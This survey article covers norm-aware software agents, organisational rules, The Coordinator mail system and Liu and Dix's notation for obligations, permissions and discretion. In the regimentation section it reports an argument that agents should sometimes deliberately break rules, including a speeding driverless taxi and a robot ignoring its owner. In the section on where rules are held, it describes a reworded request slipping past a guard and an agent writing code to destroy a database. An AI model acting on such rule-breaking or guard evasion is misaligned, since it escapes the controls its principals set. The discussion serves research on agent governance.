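# Norm-aware software agents in cooperative work and the organisational rules that bind them

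## What norms, software agents and cooperative work are

A norm-aware software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, holds an explicit representation of the rules of the group it works in, and takes those rules into account when choosing what to do. The idea comes from two research fields. Researchers in computer supported cooperative work have studied how people use software to work together since the 1980s, while those in multi-agent systems study how programs with separate goals can share an environment without interfering with each other. The two fields now share a practical problem, because companies let language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary prose) send mail, book meetings and change records. These programs have to follow the rules of the people they work among, but most of those rules were not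 written with programs in mind, and some were never written down.

### Cooperative work and the agents in it

Irene Greif and Paul Cashman coined the phrase "computer supported cooperative work" (CSCW) as shorthand for a set of concerns about people who work together with computers. By the end of the 1980s, researchers were applying the label to almost anything, from electronic mail to meeting rooms. Bannon and Schmidt (1989), in *CSCW*, defined it more narrowly as the attempt to understand cooperative work in order to design adequate computer technology for it. They use "cooperative work" to mean several people working together to produce a product or service. The term doesn't imply comradeship or equal rank, and the people need not even talk to one another. Workers at a steel rolling mill cooperate by watching and adjusting the state of the same machine, and office staff who share a set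 of records may cooperate without knowing each other.

Cooperation also creates work of its own, because somebody has to settle who does what by when, and adjust the plan when part of it slips. Bannon and Schmidt cite a long series of studies, some dating from the First World War, that found informal groups and a busy grapevine. These findings contrast with the traditional picture of an office, in which management specifies procedures, staff carry them out, and information follows the organisation chart. Where tasks are uncertain, people renegotiate the division of labour more or less continuously. A program that contains only the official procedure therefore leaves out part of how the office runs.

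In ordinary English an agent is a person who acts for another, as a stockbroker does, and Liu and Dix (1997) started from that sense in *Norm Governed Agents In CSCW*. A software agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, with some freedom over what it does and when. Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, define an agent mainly by its ability to perform tasks without human intervention. Liu and Dix adopted a list, already standard in the field, which also requires an agent to interact with other agents, respond to changes around it and take initiative towards its goals. In practice the term is used more loosely. In 1997 people already used "mail agent" to mean the program in which a user reads and writes mail.

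Liu and Dix distinguished four roles that a software agent can play in cooperative work:

- A proxy performs actions and deals with others on the user's behalf. It accepts a meeting invitation while the user is on a train.
- A mediator passes messages on or routes them. It sends a completed expense form to the right line manager.
- A translator changes the form of a message. It turns a supplier's invoice into the fields of the company's accounting system.
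- A coordinator suggests or determines which actions are open to people. It offers an expense claim to the finance department only after the line manager has approved it.

One program can play several of these roles, and even the simpler ones require some knowledge of local norms. Liu and Dix observed that a human translator working for a senior diplomat draws on diplomatic norms as well as vocabulary when choosing a phrase. The risk is clearest with a proxy, because its mistakes commit someone else. Liu and Dix held that users can delegate only what lies within their own authority, and that they remain liable for the duties they delegate, much as a government remains liable for what its ambassador does. People therefore remain accountable, which means that an identified party must explain an action and bear its consequences.

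### Norms, written and unwritten

A norm is a standard, written or unwritten, of what members of a group must, may or must not do. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) reserve the word for standards that regulate dealings between individuals, so a regular pattern in how someone behaves alone would be a habit rather than a norm.

According to Viana and colleagues, a full statement of a norm specifies whom it addresses, what activates and ends it, which action or state it governs, whether it obliges, permits or forbids, and what reward or punishment follows. The rule "Buyers must obtain a manager's approval for any payment over £5,000" addresses buyers. A payment over that amount activates it, and obtaining approval fulfils it. Like many office rules, it does not specify what happens to a buyer who skips the approval.

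That sentence is an organisational rule, a norm that an organisation has stated explicitly and can decide to change. A tacit norm is one that members follow but nobody has written down. Andrighetto and colleagues report that social scientists similarly distinguish norms that an authority creates from norms that arise from mutual beliefs about how to handle a situation.

The use of "To" and "Cc" in email is a good example of a tacit norm. A mail program delivers a message in the same way to recipients in both fields. But as Liu and Dix pointed out, people listed under "To" feel a greater need to respond, while those under "Cc" may simply take note, and the details vary with the organisation's culture. A program that answers mail for its principal needs this distinction, but no manual is likely to contain it.

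Researchers write norms with three labels, "obliged", "permitted" and "forbidden", which they call deontic operators. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) gives an example of each for agents that write software alongside people. An agent is obliged to scan its code for security and privacy weaknesses before adding it to the shared repository, and is forbidden to add code that leaks private data. The agent acting as team lead is permitted to create branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code.

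These labels differ in how far they determine what an agent should do. Suppose a mail agent is obliged to move every message with "special offer" in its subject line to the trash. Only one action complies, and a programmer can write it in a line. If the agent is merely permitted to move the message, leaving it where it is also complies, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between the two. Liu and Dix asked why an agent that is merely permitted to do something should ever do it, and whether it matters if it doesn't. A human assistant would decide using other knowledge, perhaps that the employer buys printer paper from this firm every spring. A program needs a goal, a preference or a learned pattern to decide. The range of choices that the rules leave open is the agent's discretion. Liu and Dix analysed it through framing norms, which set its outer limits, and meta-norms, which govern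 what other norms an agent may adopt.

Permissions can limit what a lower authority may later forbid. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, retell the philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's story of a king who appoints a minister to make law but gives him no power to alter the king's own commands and permissions. The king permits hunting on Saturdays. The minister then forbids hunting all week, but the ban has no effect on Saturday. In an office, a permission from head office can likewise protect a choice against a later ban by a department. An agent that takes rules from several levels of an organisation therefore has to keep track of permissions, even though a permission never determines which action it should take.

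### Regimentation and enforcement

An organisation that states a rule still has to enforce it. Suppose a company applies its £5,000 limit to a purchasing agent, and an invoice for £6,200 arrives without a manager's approval. In one design, the payment system blocks the payment however many times the agent submits it. In another, the system pays, records the breach and reports it to the finance manager, who asks for an explanation and may suspend the agent's right to pay for a month.

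The refusal is an example of regimentation, in which the system makes a breach impossible. The report is an example of enforcement, where a breach remains possible but somebody detects it and responds, usually with a sanction (a penalty for whoever broke the norm).

Regimentation is simpler and makes behaviour more predictable. Grossi and colleagues note that it also makes a system less flexible, and that the people who write the rules are also fallible and work under uncertainty. If the £6,200 is for a plumber to fix a leaking ceiling on a Sunday, when no manager can be reached, a system that refuses the payment leaves the leak running until Monday. A system that reports the breach instead pays the plumber, and a person decides afterwards whether the exception was justified.

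In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general argument for leaving breaches possible. Designers can describe every desirable and undesirable situation in advance only in small, controlled environments, so elsewhere an agent will sometimes act responsibly by breaking a norm. One of their examples is a driverless taxi that speeds with a passenger in a medical emergency. Their proposed architecture waives the sanction for a justified exception. When an agent openly breaks a rule in protest, the architecture applies the sanction but also logs the act as a signal that the rule may need reform. The argument is conceptual, and Slavkovik and colleagues chose not to build a test system. It is weakest where a breach does lasting damage, since a report to the finance manager does not recover money that has gone to a fraudster.

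Some forms of enforcement fall between preventing a violation and punishing it. Grossi and colleagues describe a check that runs after an action and undoes it if a condition fails, as a database reverses an update that conflicts with another. Similarly, a company could hold large payments for a day so that a manager can cancel them.

A system can regiment some norms, meaning that it makes them impossible to violate, but not others. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a ticket gate, which can enforce the prohibition on boarding a train without a ticket because a barrier can block the forbidden act. An obligation requires someone to do something, and a barrier cannot make an autonomous agent act. Grossi and colleagues give the duty to return a library book within two weeks as a norm that no system can regiment. Software can be made to meet some obligations, since a company can schedule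 a program to send a report every Friday, but not those that require judgement, such as warning a colleague when a deal looks wrong.

To enforce a norm, somebody has to notice the breach. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated markets, describes this monitoring as a persistent technical bottleneck. The sanction also has to matter to someone. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, notes that sanctions work only so far as agents value what the institution controls. Losing payment rights for a month will not affect a program's choices unless its designers built it to take that loss into account. Otherwise the cost falls on people, as in another example from Slavkovik and colleagues, where a household robot ignores a request and its owner claims a refund from the manufacturer.

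### Four places to hold a rule

Whether a company can regiment a rule or must enforce it depends a good deal on where it puts the rule. The company can build the rule into the shared software, the agent's own reasoning, or a monitor or guard outside the agent, or leave it to the people around the agent.

Workflow systems are the classic case of a rule built into shared software. In Liu and Dix's example, an employee fills in an electronic expense form, and the system passes it to the line manager, then to finance for a payment code, then to the department that writes the cheque. Nobody can send it to the last department first. Such a rule binds both people and programs, whether or not they are aware of it. It can refer only to things the software records, and changing it means changing the system.

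When a rule is part of an agent's own reasoning, the agent can weigh it. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, distinguish norm-unaware agents, which need external controls to make them comply, from norm-aware agents, which may comply or not depending on their goals, the penalty and the chance of enforcement. With language models, companies commonly put the rule in the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe an IBM system, CUGA, that inserts step-by-step company procedures into the prompt when a request calls for them. Prose can express rules that a payment system cannot, including rules with words like "reasonable" in them. But the model still has to interpret and follow the text, so compliance is probabilistic, as Shlomov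 and colleagues acknowledge of such methods.

A guard is a check outside the agent that tests each proposed action against a rule before the action runs, so it is used for regimentation. A monitor is used for enforcement, because it watches what the agent does and reports breaches. In IBM's demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in the customer database, and a guard ends the run before the request reaches the agent.

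Guards cannot check every rule, however. *NOMOS* (2026), a method that turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls (its requests to run other programs), does not cover rules about what the agent may say. *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes that an earlier kind of automatically generated guard has no access to the conversation, so it cannot check whether the agent followed a required procedure with the customer before acting. A guard may also be wrong. Ghoroghi, who wants an independent model of a building to block unsafe commands to its machinery, grants that such a model can drift out of calibration, and asks who would audit it and what recourse people would have when it blocks the wrong command.

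The people around the agent hold the tacit norms, and an organisation can also give those people a formal role. CUGA pauses before risky actions and waits for a person to confirm. In the demonstration, a reworded request gets past the guard and the agent writes code to destroy a database, but the pause stops it. A company can also configure automatic approval, which removes the person from this step. Kampik and colleagues list looser arrangements, in which people design and monitor a system without deciding each case, or keep overall control of whether and when to use it.

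Shlomov and colleagues tested agents with and without CUGA's policies on 26 back-office tasks. With the policies, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 49.2% to 82.3% for agents using the language model GPT-OSS-120B, and from 50.0% to 68.5% for those using Claude Opus 4.5. This is decent evidence that timely instructions help agents do office work, but weaker evidence that they keep agents from breaking rules. The score counts finished tasks, and some of the policies, such as a warning about unreliable data services, were closer to practical advice than to rules.

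A company can use all four places, but it still has to decide how much to leave open. Liu and Dix wrote that the software of their day obeyed fixed rules, whereas a human agent uses discretion within limits and so has to understand the norms as well as obey them. A purchasing agent that must decide whether a burst pipe justifies spending £6,200 also has to understand the norms, even though it is software that can refuse anything its owner chooses. The organisation therefore has to work out how its rules should constrain an agent that must also use judgement. Designers of office software faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when the people typing the messages still made the judgements.

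## The Coordinator, a mail system that enforced rules of conversation

The Coordinator was a 1980s mail program that required users to label each message by type, such as a request or a promise, before sending it. Action Technologies, a California company, sold it for IBM-compatible personal computers. The ideas behind it came from Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile who chaired the company, and Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford University. In their 1986 book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, they argued that people in organisations coordinate mainly by making commitments to one another, and that software should help them track these commitments.

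Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, traces the theory to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances are actions rather than descriptions. A registrar who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" marries the couple, and it makes little sense to ask whether the sentence is true. John Searle later divided these speech acts into five kinds: asserting that something is the case, trying to get someone else to act, committing to act, bringing a state of affairs about by declaring it, and expressing a feeling. The Coordinator's design centres on requests, Winograd's term for attempts to get someone to act, and promises, his term for commitments to act.

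The wording of a message often doesn't determine which act it performs. "It's time for lunch" may be a remark or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom. The designers therefore left interpretation to the users, who declared the type of each message, and the program worked only with that declaration.

### One request from start to finish

Winograd calls the program's basic pattern a "conversation for action". It begins with a request and ends when both people know that neither is waiting for the other. *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988) mentions a financial report that someone needs for a meeting on Thursday. Suppose Maria, a sales manager, needs the report and Tom, an accountant, can write it.

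Maria chooses "Request" from a menu. The program prompts her for Tom's address, anyone who should receive a copy, a keyword that groups related conversations, and a short heading. Then it shows the question "What is your request?", under which she can type anything. She can also enter dates for Tom's reply, the finished report and an alert. She asks for the report by Wednesday evening and a reply by Monday, so she has time to look elsewhere if Tom refuses.

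When Tom selects "Answer", his menu contains four moves that take the conversation forward. He can decline, which ends the conversation. He can promise, which commits him to meeting what Winograd calls the conditions of satisfaction, or whatever Maria would need to consider her request fulfilled. He can make a counter-offer, such as a report without the March figures, and Maria may then accept it, make her own counter-offer or cancel the request. If he has already written the report, he can skip the promise and report completion. While Maria waits, she may also withdraw the request, a move that only her menu contains.

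If Tom promises, "Decline" disappears from his menu, because someone who has promised can no longer decline, only back out. He can now report completion or cancel, with or without making a new promise. Once he reports completion, Maria can declare herself satisfied, which closes the conversation. If she finds that a table is missing, she can reject his report of completion, which returns the conversation to where it stood after the promise, with Tom still committed. Either of them can propose different terms or back out at any stage. If Tom backs out, the conversation counts as complete because neither of them is waiting for the other, even though Maria has no report.

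The program uses these states to sort mail. Tom can list every conversation in which he has promised something, or every one in which somebody is waiting for his reply. An offer from Maria appears only in the second list, because it calls for a reply but Tom has promised nothing. The program hides closed conversations unless he asks for them. It also reduces typing, since choosing "Promise" produces the sentence "I promise to do as you request". Winograd reports that a surprising number of messages needed no further text.

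### How much the program enforced

The Coordinator regimented the order of the labelled moves, so Tom could not decline after promising. But his menu always included "Free-form", for notes, comments and questions that fitted nowhere else, and users could also open a "conversation for possibilities", which involved no requests or promises. The restriction was therefore narrower than Liu and Dix suggested when they wrote that the program allowed only messages that conform to the pattern. It was also narrower than the Flores, Ludlow and colleagues patent, *Method and apparatus for structuring and managing human communications*, suggests in its full title, which includes defining "the types of communications permitted between participants".

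The program did not interpret what people typed, so Maria could label a complaint as a request. It also did not force anyone to deliver. Flores and colleagues wrote that it had "no magic for coercing people to come through with their promises". It kept track of dates and showed users what was outstanding, which is closer to monitoring than to regimentation.

Some new users nevertheless complained of regimentation. Flores and colleagues reply that nobody had to use the categories, but concede that once a "Request" label exists, colleagues can take a message without it as not making a request. Senders also find it hard to float an idea and see whether a colleague picks it up, because they have to decide beforehand whether it is a request. Politeness is another difficulty, since people often get a window closed by remarking that it's chilly, and "I request that you close the window" sounds stiff.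 The programmers who adapted the system for Italy were advised to avoid the Italian term for "request", on the grounds that only the government requests things and other people "invite".

This indirectness is common at work. In *Indirect Speech Acts and Their Use in Three Channels of Communication*, Hassell and Christensen studied the email, telephone calls and face-to-face talk of a real project group. They found that indirect forms played a major role in all three. So although The Coordinator let people type what they liked, it still interfered with a tacit norm about how to make requests.

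### Trials in companies

Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, ran a trial of The Coordinator with staff who had different jobs, worked in different places and used different computers. De Michelis (1990), in *Computer Support for Cooperative Work*, a paper for the clients of a consultancy, reports that 15 employees took part. Each attended a four-hour course and then had at least two hours of individual training from the person responsible for support, so learning the mail program took at least six hours per person.

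According to *A case study of CSCW in a dispersed organization* (1988), the trial aimed to measure how well the program worked as a communications tool and to evaluate the speech act theory behind it. Only the first aim was met. The researchers looked for changes in users' thinking with semantic differential scales, on which people rate something between pairs of opposite adjectives. The data supported one change, which was for the worse. The anecdotal evidence was far more negative, and the researchers suggested that later studies also measure feelings within the group. Users were not convinced that the program offered enough to justify the effort of learning it.

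De Michelis also reports considerable dislike of the structured language, but attributes it mainly to the amount of training required and says that the trial met no major difficulties. The trial's own report, which deserves more weight, describes the system as harder to introduce and support than anyone had anticipated. The researchers also wanted a better interface and more flexible terminology, and a small trial of an early version cannot separate problems with the theory from problems with the interface.

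Digital Equipment Corporation tried an in-house program called Contract in 1985 with a team improving existing products. The team's members turned out to be largely unaware that most of their conversations committed somebody to something. According to De Michelis, the company concluded that good software of this kind makes people more aware of their commitments, as Flores and Winograd claimed their own program did. He gives no measure of whether the team's work improved.

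GRE Personal Financial Management Services used The Coordinator on a larger scale, at 25 sites in the UK and one in Germany. A branch manager who wanted a commission cheque could send head office a request with a completion date and ask for a reply by the following day. Head office might reply that it needed more information first, and the program logged any unexplained delay. De Michelis describes how the firm used the system but not what it gained. The system seems to have suited this work, because branch managers make much the same request each time and nobody disputes that head office has to answer it.

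### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

The best-known criticism came from Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. She argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that a system based on speech act theory carries "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions".

Her argument starts from how people talk. Speech act theory treats an utterance as expressing an intention the speaker already has. Researchers who analyse recordings of conversation have found that a speaker's intention often takes shape as the hearer responds. Maria might mention that she is short of figures for Thursday, and the remark might become a request only when Tom offers to help. Software that requires her to declare an intention beforehand changes the conversation it is supposed to record.

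Suchman then asks who benefits from the categories, using an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who studied how teenagers talked about cars. Adults classed them as "teenagers", but they called themselves "hotrodders", a category whose membership they could judge and enforce themselves. Sacks saw this as an act of resistance. Suchman concludes that people who impose categories on others gain some control over them. The Coordinator's designers chose its categories, and each labelled message went into a record that colleagues could later use to hold one another to account.

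Suchman also found a tension in the designers' claims. They offered the theory as a remedy for a "panicked, confused atmosphere", yet reported that The Coordinator had been most successful where users were confident of their position and knew what authority they had. In her view, this made it a tool for reproducing an established social order. In a follow-up, Suchman (1995) stated her central point more plainly, writing that the politics of categories depends on who defines them and who or what is categorised.

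In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied with the story of his grandfather's business. His grandfather put customers' money in his pocket and paid for purchases from the same pocket. This worked well enough with an employee or two, but as the business grew, he had to know how much had come in and gone out, and for what, and the tax authorities required written records. A company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers would be in chaos if everyone kept accounts in their own way. Winograd thinks the same is true of requests and promises. People who see each other every day can clear up a vague message in person, but people who work far apart need categories they already share. He concludes that a large organisation must impose some standard categories, and that the question is how to do so appropriately.

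He largely agreed with Suchman on that question, accepting that explicit categories suit some workplaces better than others, that designers can get them right only with the participation of the people whose work they describe, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures what matters to people in a situation. By his account, this kind of system had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for structuring the dealings of researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. People were more likely to find it an imposition where they had been using ordinary email, and to value it where it replaced disorganised paper forms and inflexible data processing.

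Suchman establishes that the labels were not neutral, which Flores and his colleagues had partly conceded five years earlier. It's less clear that the program disciplined anyone. She herself cites field reports, by Bonnie Johnson and colleagues and by Christine Bullen and John Bennett, in which users took up some features and ignored others as it suited them. She suggests that the program may have owed its success to this adaptability. If so, workers had more room to resist than her argument implies. Her worry would apply more strongly to a system without a free-form option, or to one in which managers used the records to assess their staff.

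Winograd establishes that large organisations need shared categories for some purposes, but the bookkeeping analogy is weaker as an argument for labelling conversation. An accountant typically records a sale after it has happened, and the amount is the same whatever the buyer and seller felt about it. The Coordinator asked people to classify what they were about to say, when the label could change how a colleague took it. Winograd's evidence about where such systems worked includes no figures, and he helped design the product. But the evidence fits what happened at Pacific Bell and GRE, and it plausibly suggests that explicit categories help only where people already agree on what counts as a request and who has to answer it.

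### Work that does not fit the pattern

A workflow system, such as one that routes expense forms, suits the steps a designer can list in advance, but people also do a lot of work between the steps. In his 1987 paper, Winograd illustrated this with a study by Jens Kaasbøll of a Norwegian hospital ward for children with respiratory problems. Every day, the nurse who had given out the medicines went through her paper records with each of the other nurses in turn, to update the forms and check that they agreed.

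On one fairly quiet day this took from 9.30 until 13.25. Much of the time went on interruptions and on waiting for papers that someone else was using, and at most 30 minutes was effective paperwork. The nurses spent only a minor part of that half hour on updating and comparing, and the rest on talking about what they found in the forms. They decided what was true when two entries conflicted, agreed changes to some medicines, remembered a test that the nurse had forgotten and looked into why the pharmacy had not delivered a drug.

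A designer who knew only the official procedure would see redundant copying here and automate it. Winograd warned that the nurses could then lose the occasion for these conversations. He added that irregular cases will always turn up, and that a system with only rigid forms may make them difficult or impossible to handle. Kaasbøll noticed another reason the official record was incomplete. Patients could sue the nurses over mistakes and the hospital could punish them, so they had an incentive not to write mistakes down.

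When a case doesn't fit the prescribed pattern, people may still deal with it, but outside what the system tracks. Suppose Maria asks Tom for a report and he answers with a free-form note: "Should be fine unless the auditors turn up." Maria knows what he means, but the program doesn't count the note as a promise, so the report is missing from Tom's list of commitments and her request has no formal answer. If he chooses "Promise" instead, the report appears on the list, but he has committed himself to more than he meant. He could make a counter-offer with the auditors as a condition, but that would turn a casual caution into a negotiation.

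The same problem is more serious in a stricter system without free-form messages. If the manager who must approve an expense claim is in hospital, either the claim waits, or a colleague logs in as the manager and the record shows an approval the manager never gave. An organisation may reasonably accept this for commission cheques, if odd cases are rare and head office can sort them out by telephone. On the ward, the nurses spent more of their half hour on odd cases than on routine ones, and a system that allowed only the routine would have prevented the conversation in which someone remembered the forgotten test.

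## Liu and Dix's notation for norms and discretion

The Coordinator's designers fixed which labelled moves could follow which, and left the rest to users. Liu and Dix, then colleagues at Staffordshire University, wanted a notation for rules that would also show how much choice the rules leave. They presented one at a workshop in Paris in May 1997. *Norm-based agency for designing collaborative information systems* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2001), a journal version with two further co-authors, added an approach to designing such systems and a case study of an insurance claim.

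Both papers belong to organisational semiotics, a field that Ronald Stamper founded. It treats an organisation as a system in which people create, pass on and interpret signs, such as forms, messages and signatures. On this view, a signature on an expense form matters because there are norms for how people should respond to it, so anyone who wants software to handle the form has to write those norms down.

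### Whose norms a mail system contains

Liu and Dix began by ranking mail systems according to the social norms built into them. Plain email comes lowest, since it contains little beyond conventions for naming people and addresses. It does apply the norm that the names of recipients in the "Bcc" field should be hidden from the others, because the mail program deletes that line before sending the message.

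A filter, such as the rule that moves a "special offer" to the trash, adds an individual's norms. Such filters often make mistakes because they match words rather than meanings. Colleagues may also not know the filter exists, so a sender who gets no reply has no reason to suspect it.

Typed messages also rely on the norms of a group. In the system later known as Oval, a seminar announcement had separate fields for the speaker and the title, so a reader could sort announcements by speaker without searching the text. This worked only if colleagues chose the right type of message and filled in the fields the same way. Workflow systems come next and rely on the norms of a whole organisation, such as the route an expense form takes. Liu and Dix put The Coordinator at the top, because Winograd and others held that its patterns of request and promise apply across societies.

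The ranking combines how much of a message's meaning the system records with how many people share the norm. These usually increase together, but a company can impose a crude word filter on all its staff. The Coordinator's place at the top is also doubtful, because its designers had trouble with the word "request" in Italian. The ranking is more useful as a guide to who can change a rule. A user can delete her own filter in a few seconds, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to change a message type and the company's agreement to reroute an expense form.

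All of these systems follow fixed rules. Liu and Dix wanted a notation that could also express the looser rules people work under but that programmers could still use.

### The format

Liu and Dix use one form for rules about behaviour, which in their view include most business rules:

*whenever* (condition) *if* (state) *then* (agent) *is* (obliged, permitted or forbidden) *to* (action)

"Whenever" introduces the event that triggers the rule, and "if" introduces any further conditions. Liu and Dix took their first examples from credit cards. Whenever a customer has an unpaid balance, if more than 25 days have passed since posting, then the card holder is obliged to pay interest. Whenever a customer signs a card agreement, if fewer than 14 days have passed, then the card holder is permitted to cancel. Whenever the card holder buys something, if there is no special arrangement with the company,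 then the card holder is forbidden to go over the credit limit.

A writer using the format must settle points that ordinary prose leaves open. For example, a rule might say that buyers must obtain a manager's approval for any payment over £5,000. This could mean that whenever a buyer plans such a payment, the buyer is obliged to obtain approval. It could also mean that whenever a payment exceeds £5,000, if no manager has approved it, the buyer is forbidden to make it. A buyer who gives up on the purchase breaks the obligation, at least on a literal reading, but complies with the prohibition. A payment system can also regiment the prohibition but not the obligation.

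The format has no place for a sanction or an obligation's deadline. Liu and Dix mention that a card company may impose sanctions, but their rules do not include any. A program with only the three credit card rules could detect that a customer had gone over the limit, but it would have no instruction about whether to decline the card, charge a fee or send a letter.

### An overdraft and three customers

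To show how people work with looser rules, Liu and Dix describe a bank manager whose customer has gone over an agreed overdraft limit. The contract allows the bank to charge a fee. The manager often waives it, because the bank does not want to lose a good customer, but a manager who never charged anyone would cost the bank money. The bank therefore has internal rules for its managers. Some are in rule books and others are implicit. In the format, the contract and two of the internal rules come out as follows:

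| Where the rule comes from | Whenever | If | Then | Is | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the customer | an overdraft exceeds the agreed limit | (no further condition) | the bank | permitted | charge a fee |
| Internal rule | an overdraft exceeds the agreed limit | the excess is unduly large | the manager | obliged | charge a fee |
| Internal rule | an overdraft exceeds the agreed limit | the excess is small and the customer is a good one | the manager | forbidden | charge a fee |

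To show how the rules work together, suppose three customers each have a limit of £500, and the branch treats an excess above £1,000 as unduly large and one below £50 as small. The customers are invented, and so are the figures, since Liu and Dix give none.

Mr Patel is overdrawn by £2,300, which is £1,800 over his limit. The contract permits the bank to charge him, and the first internal rule obliges the manager to do so. Ms Reid has been a reliable customer for twelve years and is £20 over her limit. The contract also permits a fee here, but the second internal rule forbids the manager to charge it. Mr Osei is £120 over his limit, which is neither small nor unduly large, so neither internal rule applies. The contract permits a fee, and the manager decides whether to charge it. She might waive it because his salary arrived a day late, though a stricter manager might charge it.

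Liu and Dix call the contract and the internal rules framing norms. The contract limits what the bank may do to its customers, and the internal rules limit what the manager may do for the bank. The internal rules may allow only what the contract allows. If the manager charges Ms Reid anyway, she has broken the bank's rule but the bank has kept to its contract, so Ms Reid has no contractual complaint and the manager must answer to her employer. If an internal rule told managers to charge customers who had stayed within their limits, a manager who obeyed it would put the bank in breach of contract.

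The manager has discretion over Mr Osei only because no rule obliges her to charge him or forbids her from doing so. No rule in the table explicitly gives her that discretion, and the contract's "permitted" cannot be its source, because the same permission covers Mr Patel, whom she has to charge. A software agent would therefore have to check the whole set of rules before concluding that it was free to choose. If the bank had an unwritten rule against charging customers in their first month, the agent would treat those cases as discretionary when an experienced manager would not.

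### Unfair decisions that each comply with the rules

Framing norms apply to one case at a time. Liu and Dix point out that a manager can respect all of them and still behave unacceptably, for instance by always waiving fees for family and friends. They also consider a manager who waives the fee for men but charges women, which is illegal in the UK.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manager deals with 40 customers in Mr Osei's position, 20 men and 20 women, with similar excesses and histories. She waives the fee for 16 of the men and 5 of the women. A guard then checks each decision against the rules in the table. Because the rules allow either a fee or a waiver for each of these customers, the guard will pass all 40 decisions. It would also pass them if she had waived the fee for every man and no woman.

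More detailed rules about fees would not solve this unless they removed all discretion. The bank could add a rule that forbids managers from considering a customer's sex, but a guard can check only the decision and the facts of the case, not the manager's reasons. A woman who paid the fee couldn't detect the unfairness from her own file either, because the rules allowed the fee. It appears only when somebody compares her treatment with that of similar men.

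Liu and Dix deal with this through meta-norms, which govern the rules that an agent may adopt for itself. The manager's habit amounts to the rule "waive the fee if the customer is a man". The bank's policy of fairness excludes that rule, even though it allows each individual waiver. Liu and Dix compare this with the courts, where precedent ties the decision in one case to decisions in others.

A bank can apply a meta-norm by reading the manager's rule or by looking for a pattern in her decisions. However, managers rarely write such rules down, and may not know that they follow them. Comparing decisions requires a record of each customer's sex and enough similar cases to rule out chance. Software could be easier to inspect if its rules are readable, but a rule can be unfair without mentioning sex. If an agent waived fees for customers with an overdraft limit above £2,000, and most of those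 customers were men, it could produce much the same pattern, so the bank would have to check the results as well as the rule.

### Agents that propose rules

In 1997 the question was becoming practical because some programs had begun to learn rules from their users. Liu and Dix cite Eager, a 1991 program that monitored a user's actions for repetition and offered to complete a familiar sequence when it recognised the start. Other researchers were building mail agents that wrote filters based on how people sorted their messages. Liu and Dix expected similar agents to infer a company's workflows from the way documents passed between employees, and even to adapt one company's norms to another's.

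Liu and Dix also saw that a learned rule could do harm. A mail agent that discards a message from the managing director could hurt an employee's chances of promotion, and an agent could infer an illegal rule and expose its user or the organisation to a lawsuit. A framing norm can prevent some of this harm. For example, the company could require every message from the managing director to carry an "urgent" flag, whatever else the agent has learned. But a company cannot list every bad rule an agent might infer.

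An alternative is to write down meta-norms, which describe how people choose their rules. Liu and Dix thought this would be much harder than writing ordinary rules, since people already struggle to describe how they behave. A company might manage it with professional knowledge engineers, who interview people and turn what they know into a form that a program can use. Liu and Dix doubted that individual users could do it themselves.

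Their solution was to put the meta-norm into a procedure. In their example, a bank clerk notices that the branch always seems to accept loans of less than half the customer's monthly salary. The clerk is not allowed to start approving such loans alone, but may suggest the rule to the manager. Similarly, a mail agent can infer a filter, show it to the user in the format the user would write it in, and apply it only if the user agrees.

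Suppose an agent notices that an office manager has deleted 30 messages in a row with "special offer" in the subject line. The agent proposes a rule that moves all such messages to the trash. The manager remembers that the office's printer paper supplier sends one of these offers every spring, so she adds an exception for that firm and accepts the rule. She only has to recognise a bad rule, which is usually easier than writing a good one, and she doesn't have to explain her general principles about unwanted mail.

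This is the most practical idea in the paper. The agent needs a rule that the user can read, but it does not have to understand why the rule is acceptable. An agent that sorts mail by combining thousands of learned numerical weights has no such rule to show. The user also has to read what the agent shows her, and someone who receives ten proposals a day may well start to accept them automatically.

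A more serious problem is who approves the rule. The loan clerk takes it to a superior, who can judge it from outside, whereas the mail agent learns a habit from its user and then asks that same user whether the habit is a good one. This is harmless enough for advertisements, but an agent that learned from the manager who favours men might propose a rule that reproduced her pattern, and she would probably find it reasonable. When decisions affect other people, someone other than the person the agent learned from needs to approve the rule.

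### What a user can delegate

Liu and Dix turned to law to establish what a person can hand over to a program. They used eight concepts from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, who had noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. Hohfeld arranged the concepts in pairs, so that when one party has the first, the other party has the second:

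- A right goes with a duty. If the bank has a right to £30, the customer has a duty to pay it.
- A privilege goes with a "no-right". A customer who may close her account has a privilege, and the bank has no right that she keep it open.
- A power goes with a liability. Someone with a power can change another person's legal position, and the other person is liable to that change.
- An immunity goes with a disability. A customer who stays within her limit is immune from the fee, and the bank is unable to impose it.

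The overdraft involves several of these in turn. When Mr Osei goes over his limit, the bank gains the power to charge him, and he becomes liable to a fee. He owes nothing unless the bank uses that power, in which case he has a duty to pay and the bank has a right to the money.

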